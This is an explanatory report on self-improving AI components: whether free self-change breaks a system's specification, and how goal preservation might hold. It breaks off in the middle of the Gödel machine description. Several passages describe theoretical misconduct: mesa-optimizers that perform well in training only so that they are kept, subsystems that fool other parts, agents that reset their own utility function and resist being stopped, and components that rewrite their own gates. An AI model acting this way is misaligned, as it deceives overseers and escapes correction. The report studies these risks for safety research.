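# Self-improving AI components: when free self-change makes a system unsafe, and what could keep it within bounds

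## The claim and the terms it uses

A self-improving component is a part of an AI system that can change its own memory, instructions, tools, code, weights or update procedure to score better on some measure. The rest of the system may be ordinary software. In a delivery company's scheduling program, for example, the route planner might be the only part that rewrites itself. One claim in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, is that such a component makes the whole system unsafe. According to this claim, if the component is free to change itself, the system will stop meeting its specification, the written conditions that it must always meet.

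The claim that free self-change makes a system unsafe has stronger and weaker forms. The strong form is that the system will inevitably break its specification. Weaker forms are that nobody can guarantee any longer that the system is safe, or that the probability of failure grows with each change. An argument for one form often doesn't support another, so the terms need to be defined first.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that this machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage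 but stops before this condition, which raises the safety question; *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes it. Yudkowsky also popularized the term "seed AI" for a system built to understand and modify itself. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, such a system was to set off the explosion. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to begin with small parts of itself and with simple performance measures from its programmers, much like today's self-improving components. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. An improvement benefits the system over its whole future, but a bad change does damage for just as long, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that a change which subtly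 alters the goals could spoil everything the system does afterwards.

### Component, self-change, free, specification

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. The answer is not obvious for a present-day agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) draws the boundary around both, because a boundary around the model alone would exclude changes to the machinery that selects and executes actions. This report uses the same boundary, which makes its claim much broader than the current debate about recursive self-improvement. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* quotes Anthropic as using that term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself.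 The claim here also covers systems that fall far short of that, such as a route planner that tunes its own code.

A self-change is a single lasting alteration that a component makes to itself or to its successor. A coding agent makes one when it adds a reminder to run the tests to its standing instructions, because this affects every later patch. A reminder that applies only to the current patch doesn't count. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which internal states the agent can modify on its own, and notes that the two may contain identical parts.

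A component is free when its self-changes take effect without anyone or anything outside it having to accept them. A gate is an outside procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. An evaluator is the test, score or judge that a gate or component relies on to tell better from worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a looser criterion, under which an agent evolves autonomously if its own process settles when and what to change, with no human approval at each step. An agent could meet that criterion and still not be free in the sense used here, because an automated test outside it might reject its changes. A component that can rewrite its gate is free, even if the design includes one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls for controls on modification that the affected components cannot override.

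The specification is a rule that the whole system must follow at all times, such as a limit of ten working hours per driver. It is separate from the measure that the component tries to raise, such as parcels per hour, so the component can raise its score while the system breaks the specification. The measure can also change: the law professor Jonathan Zittrain told Harvard Gazette that refining the definition of "better" may be one of the tasks people give each new AI.

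### What a component may change

Ranked from the shallowest to the deepest, with a present-day example of each:

1. Memory. In the design of *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a second agent examines each failed task, finds the cause (a wrong date format in a request to another program, for instance) and writes a short lesson. A similarity search brings the lesson back when a related task turns up. The model's weights stay as they were.
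2. Instructions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that reads the logs of earlier runs and rewrites the prompt templates under which later agents work. It may also change a permission rule or a regression test, so even at this level the safeguards can be within reach.
3. Tools. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small JavaScript programs, tests them and stores them in a growing library of skills. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the model itself does not change.
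4. Code. Coding agents that edit their own source, such as *Ouroboros* (2026), can alter the program that runs everything above.
5. Weights. Self-Rewarding Language Models, which *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* classes as self-training agents, score their own answers and train on the scores, which shifts the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned.
6. The update procedure. Hyperagents, a system that Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, discuss, contains a meta-agent that can modify both the agent doing the tasks and its own way of making improvements.

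The order roughly follows *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which starts with changes to modular resources, then moves to the code that organises execution, and then to the learned parameters. The depth of a change is a poor guide to its danger, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates writing new skills as a medium risk and an agent editing its own system prompt as a high one, although a skill is running code and a prompt is only text.

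The deepest level needs more explanation, because a change there behaves differently from the rest. Pu and colleagues split a learning system into a policy $h$, which does the tasks; an inductive bias $B$, the set of choices that govern how the policy learns; and a function $U$, which revises those choices. With $t$ counting completed cycles of improvement, $E$ standing for new experience and $F$ for feedback,

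$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

The first line describes ordinary learning, in which the process $\mathcal{A}$, run under the current bias, turns the old policy into a new one. In the second line, $U$ appears on both sides, so the current revision procedure produces the next one.

Their illustration is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It can add a standing instruction to run the tests, which changes $h$. It can change its rule for picking training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction, which changes $B$. Or it can change how it revises such rules, replacing a direct adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules, which changes $U$. A new $U$ doesn't affect the patches the agent writes immediately afterwards, so a test of its behaviour at that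 point would not detect the change. The effects would appear with later revisions. This may matter less today than it will later. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the complaint that current approaches hard-code the improvement procedure and let only the thing being improved vary.

### How contracts between parts carry a safety argument

Nobody can test a large system in every situation it will meet, so engineers argue from the parts. They give each part a contract, which sets out what the other parts rely on it to do, given certain inputs. Take a courier company (an invented one) whose system must never give a driver a shift above ten hours. A route planner $P$ proposes each shift and estimates how long it will take. A shift checker $K$ refuses any shift whose estimate exceeds ten hours. The planner's contract $C_P$ is that, given the day's roads and weather, the estimate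 never falls below the time the shift really takes. (A realistic contract would allow a margin, and the checker would refuse a little earlier.) The checker's contract $C_K$ is that no shift with an estimate above ten hours gets through. Writing $S$ for the specification, the argument is

$$P \models C_P, \qquad K \models C_K, \qquad C_P \wedge C_K \Rightarrow S$$

where $\models$ means "meets". The planner meets its contract, the checker meets its own, and the two contracts together imply that no real shift exceeds ten hours. Computer scientists know this style of argument as assume-guarantee reasoning. Its attraction is economy. Different teams can establish the three statements separately, and when somebody replaces the planner, only the first statement needs fresh work.

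But that first statement is about a particular program. Once the planner has rewritten itself into $P'$, the old proof or test report describes software that is no longer running. The conclusion may still be true, but it has no support until somebody shows that $P'$ also meets $C_P$. An update by a human programmer has the same effect, but a company's release process normally prompts a new check, whereas a free component can change without anyone being prompted to check it.

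Suppose the planner's score is the average planned time per parcel, and it tests its rewrites on records from dry months. One rewrite drops the weather correction from the travel-time estimate. It loses no accuracy on the dry records and makes plans for snowy days look faster, so the planner adopts it. On clear roads, one route takes 5 hours of driving and 4.6 hours of handing over parcels, or 9.6 hours in all. In snow the driving takes 40 percent longer, which brings it to 7 hours and the shift to 11.6. The old planner would have estimated 11.6 hours, and the checker would have rejected the shift. The new planner estimates 9.6 hours, so the checker approves the shift and the driver works more than an hour and a half over the limit.

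Both parts work when judged separately. The planner has improved its score, and the checker has rejected every shift whose estimate exceeded ten hours. Nobody tampered with the checker, and retesting it would reveal no fault. Retesting the planner against its own score would not help either, because the change raised that score. Comparing the new estimates with real travel times in snow would have caught the problem, but somebody would have to know that the checker depends on those estimates to think of running that test. In many systems nobody has written that dependence down. The open problems listed in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) include validating how parts behave together as the dependencies between them change.

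### Three readings of the claim

On the necessity reading, the claim is that the system *will* eventually violate its specification. This is true only if the component can make some change that breaks a contract, its search for a higher score eventually finds that change, and nothing inside the component prevents it, such as a goal of its own to keep drivers' hours legal. The courier planner fits because ignoring snow raises its score. But a planner that could alter only the order of the stops, and took its travel times from another program, could rewrite itself forever without changing the estimate. The necessity reading is therefore false as a statement about every free component. Its defenders have to restrict it to components that can change a great deal of themselves, or that search very hard, and then show that the restriction is enough.

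On the lost-guarantee reading, evidence gathered before a self-change provides no information about the system after it. This does not imply that harm will follow. If the courier planner drops its weather correction in June, the guarantee is lost in June, but the first illegal shift comes with the first snow, and in a city without snow it might never come. The reading therefore requires much less than a prediction of harm would. The evidence must have concerned only one version, and the change must have affected something the evidence depended on. "No information" is too strong, since an engineer can still learn something about a lightly edited planner from tests of the old one, but those tests are no longer enough for a guarantee. A proof that covered every version the component could ever reach would refute the reading.

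The same worry applies to permissions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* examines whether a user's grant of authority still holds once the agent that received it has evolved. It proposes a fixed ceiling on authority that no evidence from the agent's own running can raise. On this view, greater competence does not by itself justify greater authority. Pu and colleagues add that a change to the update procedure may invalidate earlier verification and weaken human oversight of what follows.

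On the accumulation reading, each self-change carries a small risk, and the risks add up even if no single change is likely to do harm. This reading requires that the risk per change does not shrink too quickly as changes go on, and that a bad change tends to stay in place. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models the first condition as a sequence of proposed modifications, each with some probability that a gate accepts it although it is harmful. Whether the total risk stays within bounds depends on the sum of these probabilities. Since the model includes a gate, accumulation is a problem for supervised components as well as free ones, so a defender of this reading cannot attribute all the danger to free self-change.

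A component can also drift, which means that it gradually moves away from its specification over many self-changes, each of which looked acceptable. Suppose the courier company tolerates an estimate that runs two minutes lower than the previous version's. After thirty such rewrites, the estimate runs an hour low.

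## The view that safety does not survive free self-change

The courier planner lost its weather correction during the search for faster plans because its score did not depend on the correction. Nobody set out to remove it. People who hold that safety cannot survive free self-change expect almost any safety property to be lost in the same way once a system becomes capable enough.

### Why a property needs something to hold it in place

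The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the most general argument, in a short post on the Alignment Forum:

1. A highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge.
2. That source involves deep change, meaning change to elements that an observer would have called the core of the mind.
3. Much deep change implies strong goal-pursuits, and these act on everything in the mind, including its architecture, its constraints, its data formats and its concepts.
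4. Under such pressure an element lasts only if something makes it last.

A designer who wants a machine to go on not killing people therefore needs quite specific knowledge of what can last in such a mind, because most things can't. The elements that shape the mind's goals must shape them so that those same elements stay in place, which amounts to goal preservation. Benson-Tilsen complains that earlier research on goal preservation failed and that the field then moved on to other approaches without solving the problem. He does not claim that goal preservation is impossible.

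One commenter found the argument, especially its second and third steps, too unclear to analyse. The complaint is fair, because the post does not explain why learning has to rebuild the learner. Someone who learns Portuguese, for example, gains a lot of knowledge but keeps the same kind of memory.

Benson-Tilsen raises the hardest counterexample, a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each of its hypotheses a probability and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. Its beliefs keep changing, but the rule seems stable. If all learning worked like this, engineers could put the safety property in the part that never changes. He answers that the agency one can write down is not the true agency. Once capable enough, a program written as a Bayesian updater would come to reason with hypotheses other than the ones its code stores under that name. The rule might still run, but it would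 no longer govern what the program in effect believes. Similarly, the courier company's planner might stop using the estimated-time field to plan, even though it still filled it in.

Another commenter doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen replied that he has no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. He still thinks it highly likely that what people now regard as the core architecture will be overturned fairly soon. His guess about stability is a real concession, because if minds eventually settle, the danger lies in the period before they do and in the goals they happen to have at the end of it.

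A third comment said that much current alignment work avoids the problem by tacitly assuming that humans stay in charge of how an AI updates its goals, in which case the AI would not be free. The commenter added that goals can also shift through ordinary learning. For instance, a system might learn that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds as well, and it would then extend its old rule about humans to those minds.

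Benson-Tilsen's argument best supports the lost-guarantee reading. Engineers write contracts in terms of a component's current structure, and evidence about it loses its value when the component replaces that structure. The argument supports the necessity reading only for properties that nothing preserves, and he leaves open the possibility that goals might preserve themselves. He offers no experiment or proof. The argument's strength depends on whether one accepts his picture of what high capability requires.

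### How one part endangers the rest

Most of the courier company's system never changes, so a danger in the planner matters only if it can reach the other parts. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how it could, using an agent with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem keeps the agent's beliefs accurate. The instrumental subsystem pursues the agent's goals and relies on those beliefs to measure its progress. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, fooling the epistemic subsystem may be an easier way to register success than achieving the goals.

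The opposite imbalance could also be bad. Garrabrant explained in a comment that an epistemic subsystem with too much power might first distort the agent's picture of the world to gain more control, and then use that control to make the world more predictable, if necessary by destroying whatever is surprising. He called all this pretty unrealistic. He thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to have one part pursue exactly the purpose its programmers gave it.

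Demski and Garrabrant draw the general lesson that a design should be robust to relative scale, meaning that it does not rely on its subsystems being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks lack this robustness. They pair a network that produces imitations, such as fake photographs, with a second that learns to tell them from the real thing. If either gets too strong, the training signal disappears and training can fail.

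When one component freely changes itself and improves every night while its neighbours stay the same, the balance that the designers tested doesn't last. Suppose the courier company's checker also runs a rough plausibility test that catches clumsy errors in the planner's estimates. A planner that keeps improving its score may in time produce wrong estimates that pass the test. Demski and Garrabrant don't think that a lack of robustness to scale necessarily rules out a design, but the designers need strong reason to think the parts are at the right scale. As in the lost-guarantee reading, a self-changing component can remove that reason without the designers knowing.

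It is often impractical to avoid the trouble by never giving parts aims of their own. An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on the stairs, and this part should pursue good stairs only insofar as they belong in a house. But if it had the whole goal, there would be a second house-builder inside the first. When nobody knows how to design a part, the system has to search for one by trial and error. The search may find a mesa-optimizer, a part that is itself searching for whatever scores highest on some objective. That objective must have served the original one in the cases the search examined, but it may differ in other cases. In the essay's example, a search for something that makes pizza finds something that enjoys kneading dough. A capable mesa-optimizer might even do well on the original objective only so that it is kept, and stop once it is out of training.

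Tests alone would give little protection against this. Demski and Garrabrant take a very simple case, a program that must only ever print 1, where a single 0 is a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Let $W_p$ be the time that a program $p$ takes to print its first 0, with $W_p = \infty$ if it never does. An observer who wants complete certainty about a program of length $L$ must watch it for as long as the slowest offender of that length takes:

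$$BB(L) = \max \{\, W_p : |p| = L,\ W_p < \infty \,\}$$

This is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate. Averaging over all programs of the same length barely helps. There are exponentially many of them, and $BB(L)/\exp(L)$ still outgrows every computable function. The result is about certainty, though, and about arbitrary programs that nobody can read. Engineers can read much of a route planner and may accept a small risk, so the argument undermines a guarantee that rests on testing alone and does not make a failure likely. (Undecidability results, which come up later, limit what a gate can prove about a change.)

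Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the wider pattern. Natural selection optimised DNA so hard that in one case it produced brains, which do their own optimising. At first the aims of these brains tracked reproduction well. Once people began to create ideas and share them, the two came apart. Arbital's word for an optimizer that arises in this way is a "daemon", and the entry asks that at least one of four conditions hold wherever anything inside an AI is under pressure to improve:

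- The pressure is reliably too weak to produce a daemon.
- The thing under pressure is too restricted to contain one.
- The AI understands the danger well enough to avoid creating reasoners outside itself.
- Every subagent that the AI creates shares all its goals and safety properties, down to the same shutdown button.

A planner that can change only the order of the stops meets the second condition. A component that can rewrite its own code probably does not, and if it is also capable and poorly understood, only the last condition could still be met. That condition is demanding because each new version would have to keep every safety property of the old one, including those that nobody wrote down. A component that fails all four might still never produce a daemon, but nobody would have a reason to rule one out.

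Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Demski and Garrabrant's essay and questioned the assumption behind much of this argument, that subagents have long-term goals and will compete over them. A subagent could pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions or using only normal strategies. When Shah writes a post, he aims to write a good one without thinking about his larger goals, and he doesn't recheck every word to make it as good as possible. The objection works well for subsystems in general but less well for free ones, because a free component may be able to change its own time limit or list of permitted actions. Something outside the component has to keep those limits in place.

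Shah also thought the two-subsystem agent had a more basic flaw, in that its epistemic part never observes what the agent does. The courier company's checker has the same flaw, since it receives estimates but never the hours drivers actually work.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that engineers already contain such problems by limiting what a component can output. One model he worked on only chose which items to show a user, and he thought even a superhuman AI in its place could do little harm that way. This is a good reply where the output hardly matters to safety. But the courier planner's output is also limited, to a list of stops and one number, and the whole safety argument depends on that number.

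### An aligned system in places nobody has tested

In the cases so far, some part of the system was faulty or had the wrong aim. *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?*, a 2022 essay, instead assumes that researchers have successfully aligned an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) and that it improves itself to help them. It might gain internet access, for example, or learn to break encryption. These abilities open up environments that neither the AGI nor the researchers could reach before, and one of those environments may make it misaligned in a way too complex to foresee. The essay likens this to a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water turning to ice.

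The essay calls this the College Kid Problem. Parents who know that their child behaves well at home infer that the child will behave well at college. Let $D$ be a disaster, $e_0$ the environments within reach now and $e_1$ those that open up after the improvement. The inference fails because

$$P(D \mid e_0) \approx 0 \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad P(D \mid e_1) \approx 0$$

Even a tool that could calculate the probability of disaster for any agent in any environment would not solve the problem. The researchers would still need to describe $e_1$ to it, and only the improved system can reach $e_1$. Before the improvement, neither the researchers nor the system can even list the possible outcomes.

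The essay uses Lyle Menendez as an illustration. His father raised him to be a successful businessman, but Princeton suspended him in his first year for plagiarism, his life deteriorated, and he and his brother later murdered their parents. One family's history is not evidence about machines, and the essay warns of the risk of anthropomorphising. Its closer example is AlphaGo, the program that played five games of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee's 78th move in one game created an unfamiliar position, after which AlphaGo made a series of bad moves and lost its only game of the match. But this was a failure of skill, and supporting the argument would require a case in which the goals change.

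The 2022 essay suggests cutting the system off from networks or looking for theorems that hold in a wide class of environments. Researchers could also explore the new environments first with specialised tools that do not act on their own, although companies in a race might not wait for the results. The essay expresses uncertainty about how likely it is that some environment on the internet would misalign such a system.

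A commenter proposed borrowing the "limp mode" of aircraft and hybrid cars, in which a simple backup controller takes over when the main system malfunctions. An AI in a strange environment will make bad predictions many times in a row, so a monitor that never upgrades automatically could detect this and hand control to the backup. This would only partly work for the courier planner. The missing weather correction would show up as a large error on the first snowy day, but by then a driver would already have worked the illegal shift. The monitor could also miss a change of goals, because a system could understand its new surroundings perfectly while pursuing different goals in them.

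The phase-change argument directly supports the lost-guarantee reading, because it holds that the earlier evidence was sound but covered too little. If each improvement opens up further environments, the gamble recurs, which also gives some support to the accumulation reading. But the evidence has the same gap when human engineers build the more capable system, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano denies that self-change is special at all.

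### The claim that long-run control is impossible

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who presents Landry's reasoning for a wider audience, go much further and argue that no method can keep a self-sufficient AI safe in the long run. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces the theory under its proponents' name for it, says it is "impossible in principle" for such a system to be compatible with biological life.

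Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, defines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery, a network of artificial components that produces and maintains its own parts with no further need of people. Control of such machinery is a loop. The machinery detects conditions, models them, simulates the effects of its actions, compares these effects with some reference values and corrects them. Each of these operations misses something, and according to Ellen the gaps multiply around the loop. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps, without taking a side on whether it is true:

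1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate or act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that changes itself will therefore have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Among these effects will be some new subsystems that expand more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours such subsystems over those that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Holding the original goals in place against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
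6. Over time, the subsystems and goals that best serve their own growth replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines that sustain themselves have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore ends up destroying all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

A component that happens to affect its surroundings in ways that get it repaired and copied becomes more common, just as a gene does, even if nobody wants that outcome. The surroundings it needs may be deadly to people. Making chips, for example, takes temperatures above 1,400 °C.

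Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends almost entirely on the fifth step. The case for this step is that selection reaches further than control, because a control system can correct only the effects it can detect and evaluate, whereas selection acts on every effect that helps a component persist. Ellen adds that if error correction removes the variants whose harm it can detect, the ones that remain and spread are those whose harm it cannot detect, which would be a problem for any gate.

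This shows that control is incomplete, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that it is insufficient. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules, because their motions average out. Petillo similarly contrasts a gas, where small errors cancel, with three bodies orbiting one another, where they grow exponentially. Whether a self-changing AI would behave more like the gas or the orbiting bodies is an empirical question, and Petillo leaves the proof of the fifth step outside the scope of his post. Ellen's post contains no formal reasoning either. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, they were asked to be patient with an unfamiliar style of reasoning.

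A commenter on Petillo's post objected that small errors need not compound until a system fails. The commenter argued that people keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this. The defenders replied that backups work well in aeronautics, where the code base is not constantly changing, and that even there Boeing's controls did not stop a door from coming off an aircraft in flight. The point about changing code has some merit, since redundancy protects against the kinds of failure somebody anticipated. The Boeing example shows only that control sometimes fails. Petillo accepted that if the fifth step is false, the conclusion does not follow.

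The most persistent critic under Ellen's post agreed that the physical needs of machines exert a real pressure, but called the argument a plausible scenario and "not an absolute syllogistic argument". He pointed out that societies sometimes resist a material incentive for generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. A machine civilisation might keep up a similar restraint, with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. He concluded that the argument shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice. Ellen answered that India's few thousand years are short by evolutionary standards, and that restraint among machines would have to be practically universal to save anyone. He added that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may well be so, but it only supports caution, and the claim that safety is impossible still needs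 a proof.

Ellen himself separates two claims that correspond closely to two readings of the claim about self-change. Writing $D_t$ for human extinction by time $t$ and $X$ for the highest acceptable risk, what he calls uncontainability is the claim that nobody can soundly establish

$$P(D_t) \le X$$

over the long term. Convergence is the claim that

$$P(D_t) \to 1 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

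Uncontainability is the lost-guarantee reading applied to the human species, and the limits of the control loop give it reasonable support. Convergence is the necessity reading, and it depends entirely on the fifth step. The time scale also matters, because a result about infinite time could be true but irrelevant. Ellen puts the relevant period at decades to centuries, and reports Landry's estimate that selection would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. He gives reasons to expect a fast process, such as the speed at which machines can copy code, but no calculation for the figure.

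The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think the control problem can be solved. He knows of no proof or even rigorous argument that it can be, and notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they work on a solution. Without such a proof, the problem could still turn out to be either solvable or unsolvable. *Designing for Perpetual Control* develops his comparison between lasting safety and a perpetual motion machine. It raises the question of whether a self-changing machine will, given enough time, end up on an unsafe path if only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe.

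This is the accumulation reading, and it depends on how quickly the risk per change falls. If every change carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through 5,000 changes is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7 percent. If the risk of the $n$th change is instead $0.001/n^2$, the total risk stays below 0.2 percent however many changes follow. Which case applies depends on whether something makes later changes safer than earlier ones. The share of possible paths that are unsafe doesn't settle this, because a machine does not choose its changes at random. Landry and Ellen believe that selection will make later changes less safe. Their argument is aimed at every method of control, so it would imply that a component behind a gate is unsafe too. However, it applies only to machinery that builds and repairs itself without people, which a route planner on a courier company's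 servers is far from doing.

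## The view that a rational agent carries its goals through its own changes

Benson-Tilsen left open the possibility that a self-changing mind might preserve its goals. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that such minds normally do. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions work towards the same goal, so its current goal gives it a strong reason not to change that goal.

Suppose the courier company replaces its planner with an agent whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible with no driver working more than ten hours. The agent considers a rewrite that would remove the ten-hour limit from this goal. After the rewrite, it would accept longer shifts. But it makes the decision beforehand, while its goal still rules them out, so it rejects the change without any outside check. If Omohundro is right, a component could be free to change itself and the system could still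 keep to its specification, provided the component's goal covers whatever the other parts rely on.

### What the argument requires

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents built in a certain way. Each action in their model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of policy (the rule that picks its actions) for the next step. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, which scores every possible history between 0 and 1. The agent can choose any policy or utility function at any step. Real systems have fewer options, but if an agent that could make every harmful change makes none of them, an agent that could make only a few will also make none.

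Later scores count for less. The agent multiplies a score $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the largest total it can expect is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action $a$ at time $t$:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}_t(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}_t(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

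$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_t(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $u_t$ is the agent's utility function at time $t$. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ is the average over the futures that the agent would predict if its present policy determined every later choice. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ is the same average when each later choice is determined by whichever policy the agent has installed by then.

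A hedonistic agent scores each future with the utility function it will have at that point. It therefore does best by installing a function that gives everything a score of 1, which earns it the maximum total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. After the reset, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep collecting perfect scores, and it may be hard to stop. The theorem concerns agents that maximise their current score at every step, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does.

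An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, as Omohundro requires, but overlooks how a self-change would affect its later actions. It therefore values every self-change the same as no change. It may damage itself by accident, even though it isn't trying to alter its goals. For example, a program clearing disk space might delete a file without recognizing that the file is its own code.

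Only the realistic agent foresees the effects of a self-change and judges them by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later installs will also act optimally as judged by the first utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. It gives every observation a probability above zero, so the expected value of installing that policy is strictly lower than that of keeping the present one, and an optimal agent doesn't install it. The next policy is therefore as good as the present one, and the argument repeats. (A policy may still contain bad responses to situations that it will never bring about.)

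Hibbard had earlier proved only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies. It also allows for useful changes, such as a rewrite that runs faster and behaves the same, so designers don't need to penalise self-change in general.

This theorem covers every version the agent could choose to become, and refuting the lost-guarantee reading would take a proof with that coverage. But it relies on two strong assumptions: that the agent always finds the best action, and that it knows what each self-change will do to it. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological" and name the second assumption as the next one to relax.

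### Agents that choose slightly worse than the best

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the first assumption. They took over the same model and considered an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$ in expected value. Let $\delta_t$ be the expected value that the agent has lost by step $t$, compared with keeping its original policy. They prove that

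$$\delta_t \le \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and that some agents come close to losing this much. The proof is short. A loss of $\delta_t$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t$ at the start, because the agent discounts the future. The agent's first choice can be wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t \le \epsilon$. The second term is there because no agent can lose more than everything.

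If $\gamma = 0.99$, the most an agent can expect is 100. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, its loss at the first step is at most 0.1. This bound rises to about 0.27 by step 100, 5.5 by step 400, and 100 by about step 690. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent could lose everything within about 45 steps. A total failure in the distant future has so little weight today that it counts as only a small error, so the agent may install a policy that leads to it.

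The bound also concerns an average over possible outcomes, and Tětek and colleagues point out that in a particular case the loss can be severe much sooner. An agent could accept a policy that fails completely after some event, if the event is rare enough to keep the expected loss below $\epsilon$. For example, a planner in a city with mild winters might give up its ability to deal with snow because snow is so rare there.

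Tětek and colleagues also examined agents with other imperfections. These agents always choose the action they judge best, but they have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world, or a discount factor that is too low. Their losses do not grow with time, and self-change does not make the worst case worse. Such an agent judges every future version of itself by the same faulty view, so it never installs one that it judges to be worse.

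A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the utility function is off by 0.01 at each step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the worst loss is 2 out of 100. If the agent's predictions are off by the same amount, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)} \approx 99.5$$

and because this bound is at most twice the true worst case, some agents could really lose about half of what they might have had.

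These results support the accumulation reading, but only as a worst case. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any self-change at any time and that no human can correct it. They also put a fixed limit on the errors, and errors that vary at random might lead to a different result. If the designers discounted the future as much as the agent does, they would have nothing to worry about, since the loss as seen from the start never exceeds $\epsilon$. The danger arises when they care about the long run and have added discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

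In this model, an agent that knows it is fallible wouldn't necessarily be more careful, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same error.

### The Gödel machine

A stricter policy is to change nothing without a proof that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine on this principle. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. It works as follows:

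1. The designers write the initial program $p$. One part of $p$ deals with the world and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs.
2. They also give the machine a set of axioms $\mathcal{A}$. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, what each instruction costs, which inputs count as rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and what the initial program is. Schmidhuber shows that a program can contain a description of itself without circularity.
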